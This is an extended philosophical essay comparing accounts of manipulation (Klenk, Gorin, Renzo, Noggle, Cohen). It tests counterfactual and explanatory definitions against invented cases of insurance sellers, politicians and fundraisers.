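The politician who argues well for protecting the environment, only because the voters care about it, seems to fit the definition more easily, since she cares whether they see their reasons only as a way of winning. But this makes it harder to explain why the marketer with the poster is innocent, since he presumably wants people to see the medicine's benefits so that they will buy it. *Interpersonal Manipulation* says manipulators never pursue the revealing of reasons "as a final end". If that is the test, most marketers fail it too. If it is enough to want people to see their reasons as a means to something else, the marketer passes, but so does the politician, whose speeches would win few votes if nobody followed the arguments.

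Klenk might reply that the marketer would never use a poster that didn't inform people, whereas the politician would switch to slogans if they polled better. That is a real difference, and it also separated the tax lawyer from Bruno. But it depends on what each of them would do in other circumstances, not on whether they value reasons for their own sake.

### From careless to indifferent

Klenk first described manipulation as careless influence, and in *Interpersonal Manipulation* he called it negligent. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, also used "negligence" and explained how the term could apply to Iago. Iago plans Othello's downfall with great care, but he is negligent about whether Othello sees any real reasons for what he comes to believe and do.

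Klenk had settled on the term "indifference" by the time of *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024). He explains that "careless" too often made readers think of lazy people, when a typical manipulator is clever and scheming. "Negligent" usually means falling short of a duty of care, which suggests that every manipulator does something wrong, and Klenk doesn't believe that.

The definition changed along with the name. In the 2022 article, a manipulator disregards whether the method reveals reasons. In the 2024 version, the purpose of revealing reasons doesn't explain the manipulator's choice of method. The aim can also be a function instead of an intention, so software can manipulate. The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a fundraiser sincerely hopes that a photograph of a flooded village will help donors understand why their money is needed, but picks it because it raised the most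 in a trial. She doesn't disregard whether it reveals reasons, since she would be sorry to learn that it hadn't helped donors understand. But that hope doesn't explain why she chose the photograph, so she manipulates on the 2024 definition, though probably not on the 2022 one.

The newer wording is easier to apply, because we can often find out why someone chose a method without knowing how they felt about it. It is also broader, which makes the most common objection to Klenk's view more pressing.

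### Charm, music and a good shirt

Klenk's definition counts some ordinary acts as manipulation, which most people would find absurd. For example, a host puts on quiet jazz so that her guests will relax. She is trying to influence how they feel, and she didn't choose the music to show them their reasons for relaxing, so the definition implies that she manipulates them. It implies the same of a man who puts on his best shirt because he wants his date to like him, and of a woman who is charming to her new neighbours.

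The example of dressing up counts against defining manipulation as any influence besides persuasion and coercion, and it is at least as much of a problem for the indifference view. Klenk raises a version of this objection himself and accepts that the view makes a great many commercial transactions manipulative, since sellers rarely try to reveal buyers' reasons to them.

Some apparent counterexamples disappear because people can reveal reasons without offering an argument. Someone who shouts "Hold the door!" lets you know that somebody is coming, which is your reason to hold it. The shirt might show the man's date that he is taking the evening seriously, but that would count in his favor only if he chose it for that purpose, and many people choose a shirt just to look good. It is hard to see how the jazz could reveal a reason at all.

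Klenk's main reply is that calling the host a manipulator doesn't accuse her of anything, because he treats manipulation as morally neutral in itself. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he says it is wrong only where it violates a norm that calls for persuasion in that setting. We expect a financial adviser to explain things, but we don't expect a host to justify her choice of music. This view would also explain why parents should give their children more explanations as the children get older.

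Cohen takes the same line as Klenk. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he argues that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong, because none of the features that might make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he even counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly, and he thinks social life depends on such influences.

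But Cohen has an advantage over Klenk. He thinks influences can be more or less manipulative, with no sharp boundary, so he can say the jazz is only very slightly manipulative. For Klenk, people either manipulate or they don't, so the host manipulates her guests just as truly as Iago manipulates Othello, even though Klenk can add that she does nothing wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects more generally that morally neutral definitions only postpone the problem. If the host and Iago both manipulate, we still want to know why only one of them does something wrong. Klenk's appeal to norms is plausible, but his definition doesn't specify those norms. It also makes ordinary complaints hard to understand. A patient who says that her surgeon manipulated her into an operation thinks she has said what the surgeon did wrong, but on Klenk's view she hasn't yet said that the surgeon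 did anything wrong.

He could have narrowed the definition instead. Don Fallis suggests that people can deceive only when others expect them to be truthful. Similarly, we might say that people manipulate only when the target could expect them to reveal reasons, in which case the host and the man in the good shirt would not count as manipulators. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects this idea because lovers, parents and bantering friends can manipulate each other even when nobody expects reasons.

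That reply is too quick, because what people expect depends on the decision as well as the setting. If a man sulks until his wife turns down a job abroad, she could certainly expect him to give her reasons about the job, even though he is at home with someone he loves and they may spend most of their evenings talking nonsense. It may be difficult to say exactly when people can expect reasons, but Klenk already needs to answer much the same question to say when manipulation is wrong.

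Coercion is less of a problem for Klenk. The hidden-influence view easily separates coercion from manipulation, because coercers want their victims to notice the threat. Klenk rejects that view, so he needs another way to distinguish the two. *Interpersonal Manipulation* relies on the familiar point that coercers care about reasons. In the 2022 article, Klenk instead allows that coercion may be a kind of manipulation that also involves force and a loss of agency.

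The two answers are hard to accept together, because if caring about reasons in this way is enough to stop someone from being a manipulator, coercers can't be manipulators. The article's answer is better. It lets Klenk say that Mark manipulates Carola even though his threat works the same way as a robber's. But it distinguishes coercion from other manipulation only by adding conditions about force and agency, which a rival theory could add too. Klenk also hasn't satisfactorily separated manipulation from harmless influence.

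### Locating the failure in the target

Klenk's definition covers only the influencer. He gives a separate account of what makes someone a victim of manipulation in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*. He argues that people's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain about how Iago led him to it. If he had come to believe the same thing because of a bad dream, he would have made a terrible mistake, but nobody would have manipulated him.

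Klenk could therefore also reply that the host acts manipulatively but that her guests aren't victims of manipulation, because playing jazz does them no injustice. However, he thinks the injustice can be small, so he might not want to say this. The reply would also be strange, since it is hard to see how someone could succeed in manipulating people without any of them becoming a victim of manipulation.

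Two proposals from 2025 make the target's response part of the definition of manipulation. One is Massimo Renzo's, in *Why Manipulation Is Wrong*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his view, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, in order to make them fall short. People fall short if they don't do what they have reason to do, or if they do it for the wrong reason. The woman with dementia whose son poses as her late husband has good reason to go to hospital, but she goes because she thinks her husband has asked her to. So Renzo can say that her son manipulates her even though she does the right thing.

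Renzo thinks that manipulators use the target's ability to reason and choose, rather than bypass it. Iago, for example, needs Othello to notice the handkerchief, draw a conclusion from it and decide what to do. In Renzo's view, this makes manipulation a special way of using a person as a means, because the manipulator makes the target's own agency serve the manipulator's ends.

An obvious objection is that some manipulators try to serve the target's ends. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. Renzo replies that the friend still imposes an end on her, that of achieving her goal. A friend who respected her as a rational agent would let her decide whether and how to pursue it.

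The other proposal is Robert Noggle's Mistake Account. Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, defended it in a 2025 book and returns to it in a forthcoming paper, *The Mistake Account of Manipulation*. His earlier trickery account had trouble accounting for nagging and other kinds of pressure. He now argues that pressure works by getting people to act akratically, or against their own better judgement. For example, a teenager might nag for a new phone until his father, who still thinks it is a bad idea, gives in. Faulty mental states and akratic choices are both mistakes, so Noggle can define manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake.

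According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle also suggests that this account can be formulated in terms of tracking reasons. On one natural formulation, people fail to track their reasons when they have a false belief or a misplaced fear, or act against their better judgement, and manipulation is influence that works by making them fail in this way. In this version the target fails to track reasons, whereas for Gorin the process of influence fails to. When Tom buys the policy from Bruno, for example, Tom tracks his reasons but Bruno's recommendation does not.

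The encyclopedia mentions Cohen's doubts about whether pressure works through akrasia. Carola's lunch shows why one might doubt this. If she believes that Mark will hurt himself, she thinks eating the lunch is the best thing to do, so she isn't being weak-willed when she eats it. The father might likewise decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. Noggle could say that neither was manipulated if giving in was sensible, but that is hard to believe in Carola's case.

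People who get their way by exploiting rules pose a further problem for both Renzo and Noggle. In a case the encyclopedia takes from Joel Rudinow, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him and asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him anyway. It seems natural to say that he manipulated her as well as the officer. Yet she has made no mistake, and she responds properly to the reasons the rules give her. Anyone who holds that manipulation requires a failure in the target has to say either that he didn't manipulate her or that this is a different kind of manipulation.

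### The cafeteria and the campaign

The cafeteria manager and the politician are nearly opposites. The manager wants what is good for the pupils but doesn't show them why it is good. The politician, who we again assume will keep her promises, shows the voters why they should protect the environment but doesn't care whether they should.

| Account | Does the manager manipulate the pupils? | Does the politician manipulate the voters? | What the answers turn on |
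|---|---|---|---|
| Gorin's account | Yes, because his method doesn't track their reasons | Yes, because her aim doesn't track their reasons | Whether the aim and the method both track the target's reasons |
| Indifference view | Yes, because he chose the placement for its effect on sales of healthy food | Yes, if she chose good arguments only because they win votes | Why the influencer chose the method |
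| Trickery account | Probably not, unless he thinks that they will pay the food too much attention | Only if she is trying to give them a false belief, such as that she cares | Whether the influencer tries to put the target in a faulty state |
| Renzo's account | Yes, if he intends them to choose by position instead of on the merits | Not if she intends them to vote on the merits of her policies | Whether the influencer intends the target to respond badly to reasons |
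| Mistake Account | Only if the placement works by inducing a mistake | Only if her influence works through a mistake, such as a false belief about her motives | Whether the influence works through a mistake |

The disagreement about the manager is partly about what he intends. *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues, against the trickery account, that such a manager wants pupils to eat salad and isn't trying to make them choose it on poor grounds. Their choosing it on poor grounds is at most a side effect he accepts. If this is right, it is also a problem for the claim that he manipulates the pupils in Renzo's sense, since Renzo requires the influencer to intend that they fall short.

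But people intend the means they use as well as the ends they want. Klenk himself describes a fraudster who fabricates a distressing message and cares only about getting the money. He still intends to deceive the victim, because the scheme can't work otherwise. The manager's plan similarly depends on pupils choosing food partly by where it is. That looks more like a means than a side effect, so Renzo can probably say that the manager manipulates them.

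Noggle would find this harder to say, because the pupils may not be making a mistake. A pupil who likes salad and chips equally, and has no stronger reason to eat one than the other, makes no mistake by taking whichever is nearer. Another pupil may have resolved to eat better but know that she usually gives in when she sees the chips. If the new arrangement leads her to take the salad, it has prevented an akratic choice. Renzo could still say that she took it for the wrong reason, but on the Mistake Account the manager seems to have helped her avoid a mistake.

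The disagreement about the politician is more fundamental, because it is about whether someone can manipulate people who respond well to their reasons. Gorin and Klenk think so. Renzo's description only partly fits her, since she exploits the voters' ability to respond to reasons but doesn't undermine it. To say that she manipulates them, Renzo and Noggle would probably have to appeal, like the trickery theorist, to the voters' false belief that she cares.

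This belief may matter to only some voters. One voter wants the policies and would have supported any candidate who could be relied on to carry them out. Another chooses the politician over an equally reliable rival because she seems sincere. Both heard the same speech, but only the second voter's choice depends on a mistake. On the Mistake Account, then, the politician may have manipulated only the second voter. This is a reasonable account of what happened to each voter but an odd account of what the politician did, since she did the same thing to both.

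Klenk distinguishes manipulative action from manipulated behaviour, so he can say that the politician acted manipulatively towards everyone in the audience, whether or not each of them was manipulated. But a defender of Renzo or Noggle can ask why her speech counts as manipulative at all if a whole electorate could hear it, understand the arguments and vote for the right policies for the right reasons.

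## How should the counterfactual test be stated?

On a tracking account, the politician's speech is manipulative because of what she would have done if the voters had cared about something else. The case against Bruno rests on the same kind of claim. There are at least four ways to state this counterfactual claim. On each version, M manipulates S if and only if the corresponding sentence is true, where M is the influencer, S the target, b the outcome and m the influence that M uses.

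- *Fact version:* If S's reasons had not supported b, M would still have used m.
- *Belief version:* If M had believed that S's reasons did not support b, M would still have used m.
- *Method version:* If m had not revealed to S the reasons S has for b, M would still have chosen m.
- *Explanatory version:* The fact that S's reasons support b is no part of why M actually used m.

The fact version takes Nozick's condition on knowledge and replaces the belief with an influence. Gorin more often states the test in terms of what the influencer believes. In his draft, he writes that a well-meaning doctor who frames the statistics to steer her patient would change her method or give up if she came to believe that the framing wouldn't lead the patient to do what he has reason to do.

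The method version comes from Klenk's 2022 article, where the manipulator thinks, roughly, "I would have chosen m even if it did not reveal your reasons". Klenk adds in a note that this is not a claim about whether the influence was needed. If Tom had decided to buy the policy before he met Bruno, Bruno's pitch made no difference to what Tom did, but Bruno chose it in the same way.

The explanatory version isn't a conditional. Gorin relies on it when he sorts manipulators by their motives, and Klenk has used a version about methods since 2024. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes a similar condition: a behaviour is manipulation only if it tends to bypass people's rational decision-making and this tendency partly explains why the behaviour exists. That condition requires a bad explanation, whereas the explanatory version requires only that a good one be missing. Bruno's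 case shows the difference, since his sound argument doesn't bypass rational decision-making.

All four versions imply that Bruno manipulates Tom and that Anna doesn't. To choose between them, we need harder cases.

### Three sellers and a hundred customers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people visit each of three sellers, and that 60 of the 100 have good reason to buy the policy. Anna pitches it to 57 of those 60 and to 4 of the other 40. Bruno pitches it to 57 of the 60 and to 38 of the 40. Dennis would like to pitch it to everybody, but the regulator fines anyone who sells it to a customer with no use for it. He therefore checks each customer's file first and pitches to the same people as Anna.

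| Seller | Rate among the 60 with good reason | Rate among the 40 without | Difference | Share of pitches that suit the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 57/60 = 0.95 | 4/40 = 0.10 | 0.85 | 57 of 61, or 93% |
| Bruno | 57/60 = 0.95 | 38/40 = 0.95 | 0 | 57 of 95, or 60% |
| Dennis | 57/60 = 0.95 | 4/40 = 0.10 | 0.85 | 57 of 61, or 93% |

The difference between the two rates measures how closely a seller's pitches follow the customers' reasons. It is a better measure than the number of correct recommendations, because if nearly all of Bruno's customers needed the policy, most of his recommendations would be correct but his difference would still be zero. The last column shows how much evidence a pitch gives a customer that the policy suits him. Before a pitch, the chance that it suits him is 60 per cent. A pitch from Anna raises this to 93 per cent, and a pitch from Bruno leaves it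 at 60.

Anna's four mistakes are a problem for the fact version. Suppose these customers already had similar cover but had forgotten about it. Their reasons didn't support buying the policy, but she pitched it to them anyway, so it is true that she would pitch it to them if their reasons didn't support buying it. The fact version therefore implies that she manipulated all four. This is clearly wrong, since she made an honest mistake and would have stopped if one of them had remembered the other cover. The belief version gives the right answer, though it may be too lenient on people whose sincere beliefs are unfounded.

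A large difference also doesn't prove that a seller's pitches depend on the customers' reasons. Suppose another seller pitches only to people in work boots, because he finds them easy to talk to. Of the 60 customers who need the policy, 57 happen to wear boots, as do 4 of the other 40, so his figures match Anna's. But he would still have pitched to Tom if Tom had worn the same boots and already owned a policy. The regulator could detect this by sending in two actors in identical boots, with paperwork showing that only one of them already owns a policy.

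Klenk suggests something like this in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, where he says that causal models could help to identify manipulation. His rough proposal is to look for cases where the influencer could have used a method that reveals reasons but chose one that doesn't. This would pick out the cafeteria manager, who could have put up a sign about nutrition, but it would miss Bruno, because his method reveals Tom's reasons.

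### The bribe that nobody offered

In Frankfurt's thought experiment, Black was ready to take control of Jones's brain but never had to. A bribe that is never offered can play the same part. Esther is an adviser who recommends the policy to people because they need it. Her regional manager badly wants Tom to buy it and has read his file. If the file had shown Tom didn't need the policy, the manager would have offered Esther £5,000 to recommend it anyway, and she would have given in. The file shows he does need it, so the manager does nothing. Esther knows nothing about this and recommends the policy because Tom has two children and six weeks of savings.

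On the fact version, Esther manipulates Tom, because she would have made the same recommendation if he had not needed the policy. But the money played no part in what she did. In a note about Frankfurt's case, Gorin similarly says that Black doesn't manipulate Jones, because Jones does what Black wants on his own, although stepping in would have been manipulation.

Someone could object that the cases differ, because Black would have overridden Jones's will, whereas the bribe would have worked through Esther's own greed. That greed does reflect badly on her, but a great many people would give in to a large enough bribe, and it would be strange if this made all their honest advice manipulative. Bruno's commission differs from Esther's bribe because it already motivates him.

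The belief version seems to do better, but this depends on the manager going by Tom's file rather than Esther's opinion. If she had wrongly believed that Tom already had cover, the file would still have shown that he needed the policy, so the manager would have offered her nothing and she would have kept quiet. Suppose instead that the manager asks his advisers each morning which customers they have doubts about, and offers the money whenever he hears a doubt. Then Esther would have recommended the policy even if she had believed that Tom didn't need it, and the belief version gives the wrong answer too.

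The method version gives no clear answer because it doesn't specify why Esther's argument would have failed to reveal reasons to Tom. She would have explained it differently if he couldn't follow it, but if he had no good reasons to buy, the manager would have paid her to use it anyway.

Only the explanatory version is straightforward here. Tom's need is why Esther recommended the policy, so she doesn't manipulate him.

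Accepting this undermines one attraction of the tracking idea, which is that it seemed to explain why Anna's pitch is better evidence than Bruno's. Suppose the manager treats all 100 customers the same way. Esther then pitches to 57 of the 60 who need the policy because they need it, and to 38 of the other 40 because the manager pays her. Her figures are the same as Bruno's, so Tom learns no more from her pitch than he would from Bruno's. Yet she manipulates only the 38, while Bruno manipulates all 95. An influence can therefore be unreliable as evidence without being manipulative, and Tom's reason to care about reliability is not automatically a reason to care about manipulation.

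### Dennis and his fines

Dennis's advice follows Tom's needs because of an outside incentive, whereas an outside incentive would have stopped Esther's advice from following them.

On the fact and belief versions, Dennis doesn't manipulate Tom. If Tom had already had cover, or if Dennis had thought so, Dennis would have said nothing for fear of a fine. On the method version, whether he manipulates Tom depends on what the regulator punishes. If it fines only unsuitable sales, Dennis can, without being fined, use a fake deadline on a customer who needs the policy, and he would choose whatever pitch worked. If it also fines sellers who fail to explain the policy, he would have chosen to explain it.

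The explanatory version has a different problem. Tom's need is part of why Dennis made the pitch, because it made Dennis think the pitch was safe. So on a loose reading, Dennis doesn't manipulate Tom. Gorin's draft supports a strict reading, on which someone still manipulates if the target's reasons play "a merely instrumental role" in the influencer's motives. The strict reading implies that Dennis manipulates Tom, but also that the tax lawyer who only wants her fee manipulates her clients, which is hard to accept.

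The loose reading is more plausible, but it shouldn't lead us to treat Dennis like Anna. Anna goes by whether Tom needs the policy, while Dennis goes by whether selling it would get him in trouble. Suppose Tom mentions that he is giving up roofing in the spring to run his sister's café. This isn't in his file, and no inspector will ever hear about it. Anna would tell him to forget the policy, but Dennis would keep trying to sell it.

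The figures don't show this because none of the 100 customers had a reason against buying that the regulator would miss. For the same reason, the fact version can go wrong. It depends on what Dennis would have done if Tom had lacked good reason to buy, and Tom could have lacked one in many ways. If the most likely way is that he already had cover, Dennis would have seen this in the file and kept quiet, but if it is that Tom was about to change jobs, Dennis would have made the pitch. So on this version, whether Dennis manipulates Tom can depend on which possibility is more likely, even though Dennis's conduct and motives are the same.

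So Dennis seems to track Tom's reasons only as far as the fines do. How closely the fines must follow customers' needs before Dennis stops being a manipulator is a matter of degree, which none of the four versions specifies.

### A reason that could not have been absent

Tom could easily have had more savings, but some reasons couldn't have been absent. Suppose Leo, who is fourteen, torments a classmate for fun. If there are any basic moral truths, one of them is that the classmate's misery counts against doing this, and no change in the world would make that false. (If the classmate enjoyed it, Leo wouldn't be tormenting him.) Leo's sister Farah tells him how miserable the boy is, and Leo stops. She tells him because what he is doing is cruel. In another version, his cousin Sami says the same words because a friend has bet him £20 that he can't get Leo to stop.

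The fact version depends on what Farah and Sami would have done if Leo had had no reason to stop, but Leo could not have lacked a reason to stop. On the standard theory of these conditionals, from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, any conditional with an impossible assumption is automatically true. So it is true both that Farah would still have spoken to Leo and that she would not have. Farah and Sami are therefore both manipulators if we define manipulators as people who would still have used the influence, but neither is if we define non-manipulators as people who would not have used it. In Tom's case, the two definitions give the same result.

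Some logicians reject the standard theory and allow impossible situations. They would have to say what Farah would do in a world where cruelty was harmless fun, and it is hard to see how anyone could work that out.

The belief version avoids the difficulty, because people can have false beliefs about things that couldn't have been otherwise. Sami would have tried to win his bet whatever he thought about cruelty. Farah presumably wouldn't have bothered Leo if she had seen nothing wrong with what he was doing. But she would have to be a very different person to see nothing wrong with it, and that person might have said the same words to her brother as a joke because she enjoyed deceiving him. This wouldn't show that the real Farah manipulates Leo.

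On the explanatory version, we only have to ask why each of them spoke. Farah spoke because Leo was being cruel, and Sami spoke because of the bet. Some philosophers doubt that a moral truth can explain what anyone does, but the version still works if we say Farah spoke because she recognised the cruelty.

The method version also works in this case, since Leo might not have taken in what Farah said, and she would then have tried to put it better. However, the method version has an impossible case of its own, which Klenk discusses in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. There he states a condition that manipulators violate:

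- If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different method.

Klenk then imagines that you can influence Mr Spock, the logical character from *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs. Proofs necessarily reveal reasons to him, so you couldn't violate the condition and therefore couldn't manipulate him. Klenk thinks this conclusion is wrong because people can use good arguments for bad ends. He therefore adds a second condition, that the method the influencer chooses would reveal reasons to the target, and says that people manipulate if they violate either condition.

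The addition doesn't solve the problem. A proof always reveals reasons to Spock, so anyone who sends him one meets the second condition. An honest teacher whose explanation baffles her class violates it, because her method didn't reveal reasons, even though she badly wanted it to. Klenk's 2024 wording is better on both counts. It implies that the teacher isn't a manipulator, since she chose her explanation in order to reveal reasons. It can also imply that you manipulate Spock, if you chose a proof only because nothing else would move him. That again requires the strict reading, since you do want him to see the reasons, if only as a means of moving him.

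### Holding the mechanism fixed

The verdicts on the three cases are as follows.

| Version | Does Esther manipulate Tom? | Does Dennis manipulate Tom? | Does Farah manipulate Leo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Yes, wrongly | No, if he would have found out that Tom had no use for the policy | No usable answer |
| Belief | No, unless her doubts would have triggered the bribe | No, if he would have feared a fine | Probably not |
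| Method | Unclear | Depends on what the regulator punishes | No |
| Explanatory | No | Only on the strict reading | No |

Fischer and Ravizza's idea of looking only at the process that actually led to an action suggests a way to repair the fact version. The test becomes:

- If S's reasons had not supported b, and the process that actually led M to use m had still been at work, M would still have used m.

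This gives the right answer about Esther. The process that led to her recommendation was her thinking about what Tom needed. Taking a bribe would have been a different process, so we ignore it, and without the bribe she would have kept quiet. But the repair doesn't help with Farah, because we still have to imagine that Leo had no reason to stop.

It also makes the test less clear, because we now have to decide what belongs to the process. We could describe Dennis's as "wanting commission", in which case it would have led him to make the pitch whether or not Tom needed the policy. Or we could describe it as "wanting commission but fearing a fine", in which case it wouldn't have. The second description seems better, because Dennis's fear actually made him check Tom's file, whereas Esther's manager never offered her the bribe. But suppose the firm's software checks the files instead, and Dennis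 pitches to everyone on the list it gives him. He is like Anna if the software is part of the process, and like Bruno with a better list if it isn't. Theories on which knowledge comes from a reliable process have a similar difficulty, known as the generality problem.

We would also need a stricter standard than Fischer and Ravizza's, which requires people to act on good reasons in only some of the cases where they recognise them. Bruno can recognise that a customer doesn't need the policy as well as anyone. He would probably also abandon his pitch if a customer tearfully said that the premium would leave her unable to feed her children. If acting on such reasons in a few extreme cases were enough for tracking, hardly anybody would be a manipulator. But we can't require a perfect record, because even Anna pitched to 4 of the 40 customers who had no good reason to buy. The right standard must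 lie somewhere in between, and it's hard to see what would settle where.

The most serious problem is that we seem to need the answer before we can apply the repaired test. To leave the bribe out of Esther's process, we had to know that she recommended the policy because Tom needed it. On the explanatory version, that already implies that she doesn't manipulate him, so we don't need the conditional.

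This suggests that the explanatory version should be the definition and the conditionals should be evidence of whether it is met. We can't observe why Anna recommended the policy, and she may misjudge her own motives, but we can find out whether she also recommends it to people who don't need it, whether she stops when she learns something new, and whether her advice changes when the fines or the commission change. No single test is decisive, since Dennis passes some and Esther fails some, but someone who passed them all would be very unlikely to be like Bruno.

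The explanatory version still has trouble with mixed motives. Suppose an adviser recommends the policy both because Tom needs it and because she wants the commission, and either motive alone would have been enough. On the fact version, she manipulates him, because she would have recommended it even if he hadn't needed it. The repair doesn't change this, because her wish for the commission was part of the actual process. On the explanatory version, she doesn't manipulate him, because his need was part of why she recommended it.

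That seems right if his need mattered a good deal to her, but much too lenient if she gave it only a moment's thought. Gorin appears to have noticed the problem, because he says in his draft that manipulators of this kind choose their methods "exclusively (or at least disproportionately)" for their usefulness. If "disproportionately" is right, an influence can be more or less manipulative, depending on how much the target's reasons contributed to it. This may be the best thing to say about the adviser, but it is hard to reconcile with Klenk's view that people either manipulate or they don't.

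### Which reasons?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes tracking theorists for not saying which kind of reason they mean. This matters even in Tom's case, where all his reasons support the policy. In three of the four versions of the test, we imagine a change in his reasons, in what the adviser believes about them or in what the method reveals, so we need to know which reasons to change.

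If the relevant reasons are the target's reasons as the target sees them, the fact version gets the cases of Anna and James the wrong way round. It implies that Anna manipulates Tom. Had Tom been convinced he would never fall off a roof, he would have seen no reason to buy the policy, but Anna would still have made her argument in order to change his mind. It also implies that James, who used arguments for atheism to drive his cousin Jacques to suicide, does not manipulate him. James's plan relied on Jacques's belief that life without God is not worth living, and without that belief the arguments would have been useless to James. Like James, skilled manipulators often adapt what they say to the target's outlook. A candidate who quotes Scripture to religious voters, for example, would be unlikely to quote it to atheists.

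Suppose instead that the relevant reasons are objective ones, which depend on all the facts. The test then counts James as a manipulator, since he would have used the arguments however good Jacques's reasons to live had been. But Anna would still have recommended the policy if Tom had just inherited his uncle's fortune without anyone in the room knowing, so the test wrongly counts her as a manipulator too.

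The belief version can deal with both problems if it is about what Anna would have done had she believed that the policy was really of no use to Tom, whatever Tom thought about it. The test then depends on the influencer's view of the target's objective reasons. The explanatory version can likewise depend on whether that view is part of why she acted.

Gorin doesn't clearly adopt this reading. In his 2014 article, he refers to behaviour that good reasons support "from the point of view of the manipulee". That could mean reasons that apply to the target or reasons that the target recognises. His discussion of Jacques suggests the first meaning, because he doubts that Jacques's beliefs really justified suicide.

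Defenders of the trickery account face a similar choice about which standard to use in judging whether a reason is bad or a state of mind is faulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Claudia Mills and Robert Noggle used the influencer's own standards, whereas Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard. Anne Barnhill suspects that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point.

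A case from *Interpersonal Manipulation* lends her some support. Kelly wants Bart to vote for the Democratic candidate. Klenk stipulates that ample evidence favours the candidate, but Bart's views about whom to trust prevent him from accepting any of it, and the information he does accept favours the Republican. Kelly therefore appeals to Bart's enthusiasm for donkeys, the Democratic Party's emblem, and persuades him. The objective reasons support Bart's vote, but the reasons he recognises, apart from the donkeys, oppose it. Klenk says he is unsure whether Kelly manipulated Bart. This is surprising, because Kelly plainly didn't choose donkeys to reveal the real reasons for voting Democratic, and on Klenk's definition that should make it manipulation.

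Moral and prudential reasons raise a separate question, because they can conflict even when everybody knows all the facts. Omar raises money for a charity that treats sick children. He shows Priya accurate evidence that the treatment works and asks her for £1,000. To give it, she would have to cancel a long-awaited holiday, and she would get nothing in return. She has a moral reason to donate and a prudential reason not to. Omar would stop asking if he learned that the charity was wasting its money, but he asks even though he knows the donation would be bad for Priya.

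If only prudential reasons count, Omar manipulates Priya on both the fact version and the belief version. Her prudential reasons don't support the donation, he knows this, and he asks anyway. Every honest request for a sacrifice would then be manipulative, which can't be right. If only moral reasons count, Omar is innocent, but a fundraiser who wants Priya to hand over next month's rent also has an innocent aim, since the children need that money just as much. It would also be hard to explain what Bruno does wrong, since his customers mostly buy insurance to protect their own incomes.

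Barnhill uses self-interest more carefully in her definition. She holds that manipulation makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically or likely not in their self-interest. On this definition, Omar can leave Priya worse off without manipulating her, because believing good evidence and caring about sick children don't fall short of any ideal. A tracking theorist who doesn't want to rely on such ideals needs another way to explain why Omar isn't manipulating Priya.

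The obvious one is to count all of Priya's reasons together. Omar's appeal should then depend on whether, all things considered, she has good enough reason to donate. The standard is "good enough" because many people think that giving away £1,000 is admirable but not required, and Omar shouldn't have to believe that Priya would be wrong to refuse. But whether her reasons support the donation now depends on how much people should sacrifice for strangers, which philosophers have long disputed. If Omar sincerely thinks that Priya should give until it hurts, the belief version will allow him to ask for the rent as well.

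The test could instead require an influence to track the kind of reason it appeals to. Omar asks Priya to give for the children's sake, so his appeal should depend on whether her money would help them. Anna tells Tom that the policy would be good for him, so her advice should depend on whether it would. If Omar told Priya that donors live longer, he would have to be willing to drop the claim if he learned it was false, however much her money would help the children.

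This is an attractive way to deal with arguments, although it would need a further condition to stop Omar from ignoring the rent. It doesn't apply to influences that appeal to no reasons. In one of the cases in Gorin's draft, someone smokes in front of a recovering nicotine addict, leaves cigarettes where the addict will find them and deliberately causes the addict stress, all in the hope of a relapse. There is no kind of reason here for the influence to track, so we must again ask whether the addict has good reason, all things considered, to start smoking again. The answer here is no on any view about how moral and prudential reasons compare.

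## Does a sincere but careless influencer manipulate?

The belief version of the test depends on what the influencer thinks the target has reason to do. People can form these opinions very carelessly, so we need to know whether a sincere opinion is enough to keep someone from being a manipulator. We can compare four people to find out.

Grace hears a false rumour from a colleague that a brand of cough syrup is contaminated. Without checking it, she tells her friend Hugh to throw his bottle away, and he does.

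Victor believes that a diet of raw vegetables cures arthritis, and he urges Hugh, whose knees hurt, to try it. He wants Hugh to get better, but he would go on believing in the diet even if medical trials showed that it didn't work or Hugh's knees didn't improve.

Neil works with Bruno and sells the same insurance policy. His conscience won't let him sell people things he thinks they don't need, but he badly wants the commission. Within a few months of taking the job, he talked himself into believing that everybody needs the policy. Today he sincerely recommends it to Wendy, who already has similar cover.

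Petra shares an article claiming that a politician from a rival party sold a hospital to his brother. The claim is false, but Petra hasn't thought about whether it is true. Her friends have all shared it, and she wants them to see that she is one of them. Klenk gives this kind of sharing as an example of manipulation, drawing on the philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini's work on how sharing false stories signals group membership.

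### Too many manipulators or too few

Hugh had no good reason to throw away a harmless bottle of syrup, and Grace told him to do it anyway. So on the fact version she is a manipulator, just as Anna was when she made an honest mistake about four of her customers. The fact version does little better if the rumour is true. Its verdict then depends on whether Grace would have passed the rumour on if it had been false, and that depends on her colleague. If he repeats only what he has read on the regulator's website, she would never have heard a false version, but if he repeats anything he hears on the bus, she might well have. Whether Grace manipulates Hugh would therefore depend on where her colleague gets his information, which she may know nothing about.

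The fact version also makes Victor a manipulator, whether or not the diet works, since he would have recommended it either way. This seems harsh, because he tells Hugh openly what he believes and offers what he takes to be excellent reasons.

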